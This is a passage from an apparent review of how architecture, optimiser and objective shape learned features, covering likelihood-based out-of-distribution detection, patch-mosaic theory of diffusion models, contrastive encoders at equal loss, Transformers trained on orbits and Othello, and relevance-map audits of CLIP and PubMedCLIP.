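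The results for faces are weaker because neither change fully reversed the order. The changed models may still use some form of local prediction, or something else may also favour house numbers.

The same architecture can rank the images correctly when trained to do so. When the group trained RealNVP to raise the density of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated the two clearly. But a flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from faces still gave a third dataset, house numbers, about the same density as CIFAR-10. The group also trained flows on features from an image classifier instead of pixels, which raised the AUC for detecting house numbers with a CIFAR-10 model to 73.3%. That result is weaker evidence about the flow's structure, because the classifier had learned its features from labels.

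### Complexity, variance and typical sets

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blamed the complexity of the images, which they estimated by the size of the losslessly compressed file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. Using file size alone to detect house numbers gave an AUC of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.3% from Glow's density.

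They also subtracted the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A high S means a general-purpose compressor describes the image better than the trained model does. With Glow and a compressor called FLIF, S detected house numbers with an AUC of 95.0%, so the model had learned something specific to its training photographs, but general smoothness had a larger effect on the raw density. But the correction depends on the compressor. For a Glow model of clothing, the AUC for detecting digits was 99.7% with FLIF and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

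Nalisnick and colleagues had offered a different explanation, based on variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. In the three colour channels, the variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for photographs. They showed, using an approximation for flows with a constant volume term, that the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher density whatever the model's weights.

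Variance alone seems to explain too little of the gap. If a model treated every pixel as an independent Gaussian with the variance of the photographs, house numbers would gain only about 0.13 bits per dimension, while Glow's gap was about 1.08. Two artificial datasets from Serrà and colleagues separate the explanations better. In one, each image is random noise, and in the other, a single random colour. Individual pixels have the same mean and variance in both, so the relations between pixels must explain why a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 8.22 bits per dimension for the noise and only 0.25 for the plain colours.

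(Another experiment, in which the group averaged blocks of noise to make it progressively simpler, can't separate the two, because averaging also reduces the variance. The same is true of Nalisnick and colleagues' finding that making images greyer raises their density.)

Complexity and neighbour prediction are compatible explanations. An image compresses well largely because its pixels are predictable from one another, and coupling layers exploit the same predictability. The masks and bottlenecks show how much the model's structure matters, since switching from the checkerboard mask to the cycle mask did not change the complexity of the digits.

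More fundamentally, density may be the wrong score even for a perfect model, as it was for the distance-based detectors. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) attribute the wrong order to a mismatch between the regions where a model's density is highest and its typical set, where nearly all its samples fall. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at zero, where the log-density is about 2,200 bits above that of a typical sample, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore propose testing whether an image's likelihood is typical, instead of whether it is high.

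The test works in several of the difficult cases, but it can't identify other images whose likelihoods fall in the normal range. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple version that flags unusually high or low likelihoods. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 84.5% for house numbers but 45.8% for faces.

The masks also limit this explanation. The true density of clothing images ranks clothing and digits in only one order on average. The checkerboard and cycle-mask flows ranked them in opposite orders after training on the same data with the same objective, so at least one order came from the flow's architecture rather than the true density. The experiment doesn't show which. The cycle mask gives the order that users want, but typical sets are a reason to doubt that the true density does too.

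### A denoiser that can only memorise

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that input complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods that diffusion models assign. However, people mostly use these models to generate images, where the architecture's effect is more welcome.

To train a diffusion model, a developer mixes each training image x with Gaussian noise ε to form y = ax + bε, where a² + b² = 1. A network D learns to recover x by minimising the average of ‖D(y) − x‖² at many noise levels. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it towards D's prediction as the noise level falls.

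For a finite training set x₁, …, x_N, the exact minimiser has a simple form. The best guess under squared error is the average of the possible clean images, weighted by their probability given y. Only the N training images are possible, so

D*(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) xᵢ,  wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − axᵢ‖²/2b²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − axⱼ‖²/2b²).

Suppose the training set has one all-black and one all-white image, each with 1,024 pixels of value −1 or 1, and that a² = b² = 0.5. If y is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey, the white image's weight is about 4 trillion times the black image's. The next step makes y brighter, which further increases the white image's weight. As b approaches zero, all the weight goes to a single training image, and the process ends at that image.

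A diffusion model that minimised the loss exactly on any finite training set could only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that anything new in the output comes from the network's failure to reach this minimum. They set out to explain why this failure produces sensible images.

### New images from local patches

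Convolutional networks have two relevant restrictions. Each output pixel depends mainly on a window of nearby input pixels, which is locality. And because the network applies the same weights everywhere, moving the input moves the output by the same amount, which is translation equivariance. Kamb and Ganguli derived the exact minimiser of the loss among all functions with these restrictions. For the pixel at position u, it is

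D(y)(u) = Σ_q w_q c_q,  w_q ∝ exp(−‖y_u − aq‖²/2b²),

where y_u is the window around u, q ranges over all patches of that size in the training images, and c_q is the central pixel of q. The formula is the same as before, with patches in place of whole images.

With equivariance alone, the minimiser could generate only shifted copies of training images. With locality, distant parts of an image can match patches from different training images. If the network is also equivariant, those patches can come from any position. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic and prove that, if the generation process converges, each pixel equals the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches that pixel's surroundings.

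With the black and white images and a 3 × 3 pixel window, this means each pixel must have the majority colour of its window. An isolated white pixel fails, and so does a white square on black, because the window around each corner pixel of the square contains four white pixels and five black. Stripes at least two pixels wide pass. A training set of two images therefore allows about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes on a canvas 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around.

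Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory with trained networks by starting both from the same noise. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the medians from their main comparison (the abstract gives 0.94 to 0.96 for the best model on each dataset):

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
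| U-Net | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again. The best theory for the U-Net on CelebA was a version in which patches keep their original position. The U-Net's layers can cover the whole image, including its edges, so the network can determine each pixel's position. The ResNet's windows are at most 17 pixels wide, in an image 32 pixels wide. The U-Net generated better-structured faces than the ResNet from the same training data.

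Even the way a network handles the edges of an image affects what it generates. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which provides some information about the position of pixels near the border. When Kamb and Ganguli made the edges wrap around instead, ResNets trained on handwritten digits produced more texture and fewer recognisable digits, as the theory predicted.

*Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes the local theory as, in a sense, an exact solution to the problem of understanding training dynamics. That seems too strong, because the theory gives the best function under the restrictions but doesn't describe how the optimiser reaches it. The theory also needs a window size for each noise level, and Kamb and Ganguli calibrated those sizes to the trained networks.

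### Trousers with three legs

The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. The theory produced the same errors from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli trace them to the last part of the process, when the windows are less than about five pixels wide. One part of the image can then develop into a realistic leg regardless of how many legs form elsewhere.

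Locality thus causes both the new images and their faults. It is less certain that the architecture causes the locality. A U-Net could use the whole image at every step, yet its effective windows also shrink to a few pixels, so training must contribute. When little noise remains, neighbouring pixels may be enough to remove most of it, in which case using distant ones would reduce the loss only slightly. The architecture sets a strict limit on window size only in networks such as the ResNet, and even there the windows at late steps are much smaller than the limit.

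### Patterns that follow the contours

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) studied when a network stops memorising. They trained U-Nets on between 1 and 100,000 faces. Networks trained on up to 100 faces reproduced their training images. They also trained pairs of networks on separate sets of faces and generated images from both, starting from the same noise. When each set had 100,000 faces, the two networks generated nearly identical images, which resembled nothing in either training set.

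The U-Net architecture alone doesn't prevent memorisation. With the same objective, the network memorised or generalised depending on how many images it was trained on. A strictly local network with small windows, by contrast, could generate new images from only two examples.

To find out what the networks had learned, the group examined how the output changes with the input. Near a noisy image y, their denoiser works approximately as

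D(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ,

where the eₖ are perpendicular patterns that depend on y, and each λₖ sets how much of a pattern the network keeps. In networks trained on faces, the patterns were waves that ran along contours and across smooth regions. The group calls them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. (Their frequencies describe detail within the image, unlike the frequency bias of supervised networks.)

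Such patterns suit images with smooth regions and smooth outlines. For artificial images of this kind, mathematicians know how fast the best possible denoiser's error falls as the noise decreases. The error of U-Nets trained on 100,000 of these images fell at close to that rate.

The group then chose images for which these patterns are a poor fit. Pictures of a single disk can differ in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness and background brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns and removes everything else. The trained network kept those five, but it also kept waves along the outline and in the background that don't reflect how the images vary, so some noise remained. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise level fell.

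In another test, the group rearranged the pixels of every face in the same scrambled order. Scrambling loses no information and doesn't change the statistics of the noise, so the best possible denoiser would do as well as before. The U-Net did substantially worse. Neither the objective nor a lack of information in the data can explain this. The remaining explanation is that scrambled images don't suit a network built to use relationships between neighbouring pixels.

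Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute these biases to architecture and optimisation without separating their effects. They suspect that convolutions produce the waves and that interactions with the ReLU units adapt the waves to the contours.

### Generators with attention

Many current generators use attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part. Kamb and Ganguli tested their theory on a publicly available U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² over 100 images fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the exact minimiser that only memorises. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to turn part of the patch mosaic into a coherent object and smooth the background around it. Attention may correct some of the faults that locality causes, but training the same U-Net with and without attention would test this more firmly.

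A diffusion transformer (DiT) replaces the convolutional network with a transformer that works on patches of the image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) compares the geometry of the two kinds of network, averaged over random settings of their weights. Convolutional U-Nets fit the account by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, but the transformer does not appear to favour harmonic patterns. Many directions in its geometry are tied, and larger patches increase the number of ties. The results on waves and contours therefore can't be assumed to apply to transformers, which may have unintended preferences of their own.

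Comparing trained generators of different kinds is harder. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) studies only U-Nets, because controlled comparisons of architectures are "delicate". Matching the training loss is also difficult for diffusion models, because a network that came close enough to the minimum would only reproduce its training set.

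## Encoders and sequence models compared at equal training loss

Suppose two models train on the same data with the same objective, reach the same loss, and still learn different features. The objective alone can't explain the difference, because both models score equally on it. The cause must be the architecture, the optimiser or chance, such as the random starting weights. Repeating the training several times shows how much chance contributes.

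For this test, the losses should be measured on new examples, so that memorisation doesn't distort them. They also have to match closely, because a feature that matters a lot to a user may hardly affect the loss. If a feature helps a language model predict one word in 1,000 and lowers the loss on that word by 1, it lowers the average loss by only 0.001. If two models have losses of 3.204 and 3.206, the first may have learned two such features that the second hasn't, just because it fits the text slightly better.

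### Contrastive encoders

Saunshi and colleagues proved that shuffling an encoder's vectors can ruin it for classification without raising its loss. They also tested ordinary training in experiments. The simplest used inputs of 1s and −1s, as in their theoretical example, with 50 coordinates. A weighted sum of the first 10 determined the label, and the augmentation randomly shrank the other 40. The first two encoders in the table are theoretical, and the results for the others are averages over 10 training runs.

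| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, keeps the label | 4.939 | 100% |
| Theoretical, scrambles the label | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network, Adam with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two networks have almost identical losses, but their accuracies differ by about 15 points, which is more than chance explains. Their training differed only in weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Because weight decay acts much like a penalty on large weights, it is debatable whether it belongs to the optimiser or the objective. The group also chose the weight decay strength from seven settings by downstream accuracy, which favours the network that used it. Their plots show that switching between Adam and SGD can also change the same network's accuracy.

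The linear encoder had the highest loss but the best accuracy of the trained encoders. A two-layer network can learn to read the signs of the 40 rescaled coordinates, which identify the input but are unrelated to the label. A linear encoder can't separate a coordinate's sign from its size, so it matches copies best by using the first 10 coordinates.

On CIFAR-10, the group compared a ResNet with two networks that divide the image into patches: a Vision Transformer (ViT), which connects the patches by attention, and an MLP-Mixer, which connects them by fully connected layers. They plotted accuracy against the loss on new images throughout training. The three networks behaved very similarly with all of SimCLR's augmentations, but differed more without random cropping and flipping.

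The largest difference appeared when the group overwrote 16 pixels of every altered copy with a 128-bit code that identified the original photograph. The ViT and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but classifiers built on them performed close to chance. The ResNet did not use the code, and classifiers built on it still performed well. Although the losses differ, the objective can't explain the ResNet's better features, because using the code lowers the loss.

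The result also helps explain Chen and colleagues' experiments with random bits. Each of their bits filled a whole channel, and fewer than 15 of them made an encoder ignore the picture. Yet the ResNet ignored the 128-bit code when its bits were confined to 16 pixels. Whether an encoder learns a feature therefore seems to depend on how easily it can extract the feature, as well as on how well the feature identifies the image.

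Saunshi and colleagues found similar differences with news articles on four topics. They compared a model that averaged word vectors, ignoring word order, with a GRU (a recurrent network) and a Transformer. When the augmentation dropped 30% of the words, the Transformer reached a very low contrastive loss but failed to separate the topics. Shuffling the remaining words helped it only partly. When the two augmented copies were random halves of an article, the GRU failed too. The averaging model reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation, despite a somewhat higher loss.

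Changing the objective could also fix the failure. When the group sometimes used the full article as one of the copies, both the GRU and the Transformer learned to separate the topics. So even here, where architecture made a large difference, its effect depended on the augmentation.

In the experiments with coordinates and codes, as in the coloured-arrow example, the preferred features were unrelated to the labels, so the affected encoders led to wrong answers rather than a Clever Hans effect.

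### Text models with the same predictions

Nobody knows the lowest contrastive loss that a network could reach on photographs, so it is hard to tell whether two encoders have finished learning. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by generating text from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between hidden states and produces a word from each), and a restricted version of the language model OPT. This let them calculate the lowest possible loss for each kind of text and generate as much as they needed.

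The sequence models learned to fill in a hidden word. At the lowest possible loss, a model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so two models that reach this loss make the same predictions and can differ only in how they compute them. But two contrastive encoders with the same loss may give completely different outputs.

The group trained Transformers on the grammar and OPT text and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on the hidden Markov text. They then tested the representations on other tasks, such as identifying a hidden symbol of the grammar. Larger models did better than smaller ones even when their losses were almost equal. The accuracy of a linear classifier on the representations rose by 6.9 points for the grammar, 4.5 for the hidden Markov text and 2.0 for the OPT text. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after a model's loss had levelled off.

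In another experiment, they added a second training goal meant to make the representation worse for later tasks without affecting the predictions. They also tested a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose representation is the list of true probabilities. The results table covers two tasks on the grammar text, where the lowest possible loss is 3.196.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
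| Transformer, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, with the harmful goal | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest loss but also the lowest accuracy on both tasks, so slightly better predictions alone can't explain the better representations.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training algorithms have an implicit bias towards representations that transfer well. But the experiment with the harmful goal changes the objective, so it only shows that a worse Transformer exists at nearly the same loss. The comparison of model sizes changes the architecture. The experiment with longer training comes closest to isolating the optimiser because it keeps the data, objective and architecture the same, although the loss may still be falling very slightly.

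### Flat minima

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight), which is smaller at flatter minima.

For example, suppose a model computes w₁w₂x and has the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both give zero loss and the same outputs. The Hessian trace at any minimum is w₁² + w₂², so it is 2 for the first pair and about 16.1 for the second.

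Even a perfect text model can't predict every hidden word with certainty, so individual examples keep pushing the weights around after the average loss has reached its minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that these pushes make SGD drift among the minimisers towards a smaller trace. Their proof assumes that the minimisers form a smooth surface and that the learning rate η is very small. The drift takes a number of steps proportional to B/η², where B is the number of examples per step. The experiments used AdamW instead of SGD, with 4,096 examples per step, so the theorem doesn't directly explain their results.

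Flatness went along with higher accuracy in the experiments. On a third grammar task, the normally trained Transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the one trained with the harmful goal had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. But this is a correlation, and flatter minima don't always have better features. In the two-weight example, the hidden value w₁x is equally useful to a linear classifier at both minima.

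Liu and colleagues proved a direct link for one artificial language, in which every sentence has equal numbers of left and right brackets. A model has to restore one missing bracket, which is always of the kind that appears less often among the visible ones. It can therefore find the answer by counting the visible brackets, which takes two hidden units. It can also reach a loss of zero by combining many random features, which the group calls a "cheating" solution.

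The flattest solution provably transfers to the new task of counting the imbalance in arbitrary strings. With n labelled examples of that task, the probability of perfect performance is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or about 99.9% for ten examples. So if training reaches the flattest solution, its implicit bias prevents the model from being right for the wrong reason. These results support the claim that the learning machine affects which features a model learns, but not the claim that this effect is usually harmful.

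### A model of planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets well by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits learns something like Newton's law.

They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in a sequence, using 10 million simulated solar systems with one sun and up to 10 planets each. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. For positions 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

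To find out what else the Transformer had learned, the group developed an "inductive bias probe". They fine-tune a model on a small artificial data set D, which gives a predictor m_D, and repeat this with many data sets. In each one, the correct output depends only on the true state φ(x) behind an input x. When there are finitely many states and two possible outputs, the probe consists of two quantities:

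R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB is high if the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes different states. For example, if a walker starts at position 1 on a line, the sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a model that uses position should give them the same output. A model that gives every input the same output has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

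For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, with outputs that were linear functions of the state, and fine-tuned the Transformer separately on each data set. They compared its predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The Transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

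Vafa and colleagues use "inductive bias" to mean the tendencies of a trained model. This is a broad sense of the term, because the training data and objective helped create those tendencies. The orbit experiment also includes no second architecture with the same loss, so it can't establish that the Transformer's structure caused the result.

### The force law

The group next fine-tuned the Transformer to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

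F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the Transformer predicted the others poorly.

The group then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's law. It found Newton's law every time when the oracle made the predictions.

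Vafa and colleagues conclude that the Transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model's predictions, so the formulas may differ partly because the search is unstable when predictions are poor. The five formulas are weaker evidence that the Transformer learned five different laws than the oracle's success is that it didn't learn the true one.

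Another problem is that a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so even a perfect physicist couldn't infer the mass accurately from the orbit. Two of the group's other tests reduce this concern. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses and lets the forces be calculated from the positions alone. They also trained a Transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses, and the search still returned the wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

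### A wrong reason or another sufficient description?

This doesn't fit the definition of a Clever Hans effect, whether the task is to predict a planet's position or to predict forces. The shape and timing of an orbit are relevant to where the planet will be, so a model that uses them gives right answers for a good reason, though a different one from Newton's. When the task is to predict forces, the Transformer gives wrong answers.

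The Transformer seems to have learned something that was enough to predict these orbits but not to do the new task. The experiments don't show that it learned Kepler's ellipses in particular. A Clever Hans effect would arise if someone took its accurate predictions as evidence that it could handle gravity in general. The simulated planets didn't attract one another, so the test data could not reveal whether the model only worked for undisturbed orbits. Adding a heavy second planet would test this, because its pull would distort the ellipses.

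*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a published reply, accepts that Transformers can fail to learn Newton's laws but attributes the failure to how the original experiment represented space and time. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. This representation doesn't encode that neighbouring bins are close together, and the reply finds that the network doesn't fully learn a good spatial map during training.

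The reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, proposes three inductive biases. Nearby places should have similar representations, a little noise in the observed positions shouldn't disrupt the predictions, and the network should give the recent past more weight than the remote past. The paper reports that a Transformer trained with these biases begins to infer the gravitational forces, while one trained without them often predicts accurately by another strategy.

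The reply also finds that the length of context, meaning how many past positions the Transformer can use, controls which kind of model it learns. A simple calculation suggests why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

x_{t+1} ≈ 2x_t − x_{t−1} + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only the last few positions has to work out a, whereas one that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue its shape. Both can predict the next position accurately.

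This supports the claim that architecture can determine which of two sufficient descriptions a model learns. But not all three proposed biases belong to the architecture, since training a model to tolerate noise changes the data or the objective. Vafa and colleagues also cite work by Lemos and colleagues, in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity. Zaliaduonis and colleagues found that more data can't replace such structural constraints in contrastive encoders when paired examples don't vary in every factor.

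### Five architectures on one board game

Vafa and colleagues used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, for a more closely matched comparison of architectures. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from the earlier moves. They applied the probe, using the full board as the true state, and fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs. In the table, an R-IB or D-IB of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

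| Network | Legal top predictions | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on majority colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.563 | 0.610 | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.682 | 0.728 | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0% |

The last three networks score the same on legal moves but differ by up to 3.3 points on the new task. Some of this gap may come from how easily each network learns that task. Without any training on moves, Mamba-2 reached 82.1% and the Transformer 75.4%, so the Transformer gained more from that training, although Mamba-2 ended higher.

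Matching networks by their share of legal moves is also less strict than matching them by loss. In the group's other test, where a walker moves along a line of five positions, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time. But "stay" is legal at every position, so a network that always predicted it would score 100% without tracking the walker's position. On this task, the Transformer had an R-IB of 0.483, while the other networks ranged from 0.571 to 0.782.

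All five networks were more likely to treat two different Othello boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, a network often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. The training objective rewards correct next moves, so it explains this shared tendency better than any one architecture does.

### When architecture makes little difference

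Farndale and colleagues write that the choice of encoder architecture has little effect on simplicity bias. Their experiments used only ResNets, so the statement rests on a paper they cite, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022), by Francesco Pinto, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania. As its title indicates, that paper compares convolutional networks with Transformers on robustness, which usually means accuracy on altered or unfamiliar inputs. Two networks can be similarly robust while relying on different features.

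Other evidence is consistent with Farndale and colleagues' statement. In Shah and colleagues' supervised experiments, four standard image networks all relied on a handwritten digit and ignored the photograph beside it. Saunshi and colleagues' three architectures also behaved alike with SimCLR's full augmentations.

These findings are compatible with the experiment on identifying codes if architectures all prefer simple features but differ in which features are simple for them. A large digit may be easy for all of them, whereas a code in 16 pixels seems to be easier for a ViT than for a ResNet. Replacing one network with another would then make little difference for the digit but a large difference for the code.

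The similar results with full augmentations might instead mean that the objective had ruled out bad encoders, so the choice of architecture no longer mattered. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by subtracting from each vector the average vector of its class before computing the loss. With the same augmentations, a ResNet trained this way had a low loss but poor accuracy. Liu and colleagues object that the subtraction effectively changes the architecture. Even so, the result shows that the objective allows bad encoders, so the three ordinary networks may have avoided them because of a bias they share.

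## Audits of trained models with explanation methods

Most people who use an image encoder download a pretrained one. They can't retrain it with another architecture to see whether its features change, but they can trace its outputs back to the parts of the image that produced them. Kauffmann and colleagues did this in a 2024 preprint with four released encoders and several anomaly detectors, and based their claim about the learning machine on the results.

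### Dividing a similarity among pairs of features

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also produced the maps of the anomaly detectors, divides a single output of a network among the neurons of one layer after another. Neuron j receives the relevance

R_j = Σ_k ( z_jk / Σ_j z_jk ) R_k,

where R_k is the relevance of neuron k in the layer above and z_jk is the amount that j contributed to k. If one neuron contributed 3 units to k and another contributed 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of k's relevance.

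An encoder has no single score to divide. The similarity of two images, Φ(x)·Φ(x′), depends on both images at once, so a feature in one image matters only in combination with features in the other. BiLRP, a version of LRP for similarities, therefore assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each image:

R_jj′ = Σ_kk′ ( z_jk z_j′k′ / Σ_jj′ z_jk z_j′k′ ) R_kk′.

There is a quicker way to compute the same thing. For each output Φ_k of the encoder, the researcher makes an ordinary LRP map of both images, multiplies every entry of one map by every entry of the other, and adds up the results over all outputs:

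BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′)).

Suppose a scan has only two features, the state of the lungs, l, and the lettering, t, and a linear encoder outputs Φ₁ = l + 2t and Φ₂ = l. Scan A has l = 1 and t = 1, so its vector is (3, 1). Scan B has l = 1 and t = 2, so its vector is (5, 1). Their similarity is 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16, which BiLRP divides as follows:

| | Lungs in B | Lettering in B |
|---|---|---|
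| Lungs in A | 2 | 4 |
| Lettering in A | 2 | 8 |

Half of the similarity comes from lettering matched with lettering, and only an eighth from lungs matched with lungs. Because this encoder is linear, we can also calculate from the table that erasing the lettering from both scans would leave a similarity of 2.

A 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so two images have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs. Kauffmann and colleagues added up the pairs within larger patches and drew the strongest connections as lines between the two images.

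### COVID-19 scans from two sources

To simulate the early months of the pandemic, when scans of COVID-19 patients were scarce, the group combined two collections of chest X-rays. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected the first before the pandemic, so all 2,597 of its scans were negative. The second, a public GitHub collection from many sources, had 342 positive and 193 negative scans. The group trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations and tested it on 140 scans from other patients. Half of these were positive, and the 70 negatives included 25 from GitHub and 45 from the NIH.

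The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but on the GitHub scans alone its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it labeled 10 of the 25 negative scans (40%) as positive. That percentage is a rough estimate because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 59%.

A rule that ignored the disease and called every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would have a balanced accuracy of 82.1% on the same test, only 6.5 points below PubMedCLIP's classifier. The labelled training data favoured such a rule, since about 94% of the negative scans came from the NIH and none of the positive ones did. Any encoder that reveals where a scan came from would therefore put the classifier at risk of learning this rule.

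The relevance maps suggest that PubMedCLIP reveals a scan's source through the lettering. BiLRP highlighted the lettering that positive scans share, and LRP maps of the classifier showed that lettering, mostly in the upper right corner, could also count against the disease. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false positives to the difference between the two sources. The negative GitHub scans lacked the marks that the classifier associated with negative NIH scans, so it often classified them as positive.

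This explanation is plausible, but the group reports no test in which they covered the lettering and ran the classifier again. The two sources could also differ in contrast or in how the patients were positioned. According to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs instead and found that certain models detected COVID-19 just as well. Those models had supervised training on COVID-19 scans, so a model can learn to rely on the wrong parts of an X-ray from labelled data alone, without an unsupervised encoder. This finding weakens the case for blaming the whole failure on PubMedCLIP's inductive biases.

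### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

The group compared the other three encoders, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, with a network trained on ImageNet's labels. They trained linear classifiers on each to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. BiLRP maps suggested that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a printed logo in the corner of both photographs, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks. On photographs of people holding fish, all three responded to the people, CLIP mainly to their faces and the other two to their bodies.

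The researchers then inserted a similar logo into all 400 truck photographs in the test set, so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. For the fish test images, they used an object detector to select photographs with people, and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person was less predictive of the species. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
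|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

(The text of the supplement gives slightly different accuracies for the original trucks, such as 86.6% for CLIP.)

The truck result is convincing because only the logo changed. CLIP's classifier made 18 more errors on the altered photographs, for a total of 78. About 43 of those (55.1%) were trucks that it classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% of errors for the other encoders.

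The fish result is harder to interpret. Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people in the picture than without them, but SimCLR did equally well in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't show that people caused its drop from 82.2% to 78.6%. The kinds of error are better evidence. In more than 70% of its errors on fish with people, each encoder chose one of the six species that people most often hold in the original data, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

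Photographs with people also lay close together in plots of the supervised network's representations. The network therefore had information about people, but its classifier seems to have relied on that information less.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture, because CLIP also differs in its training data and objective. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that text and faces help CLIP match images to captions. If so, the captions matter too, because text and faces can only help if the captions mention the companies or people in the images often enough.

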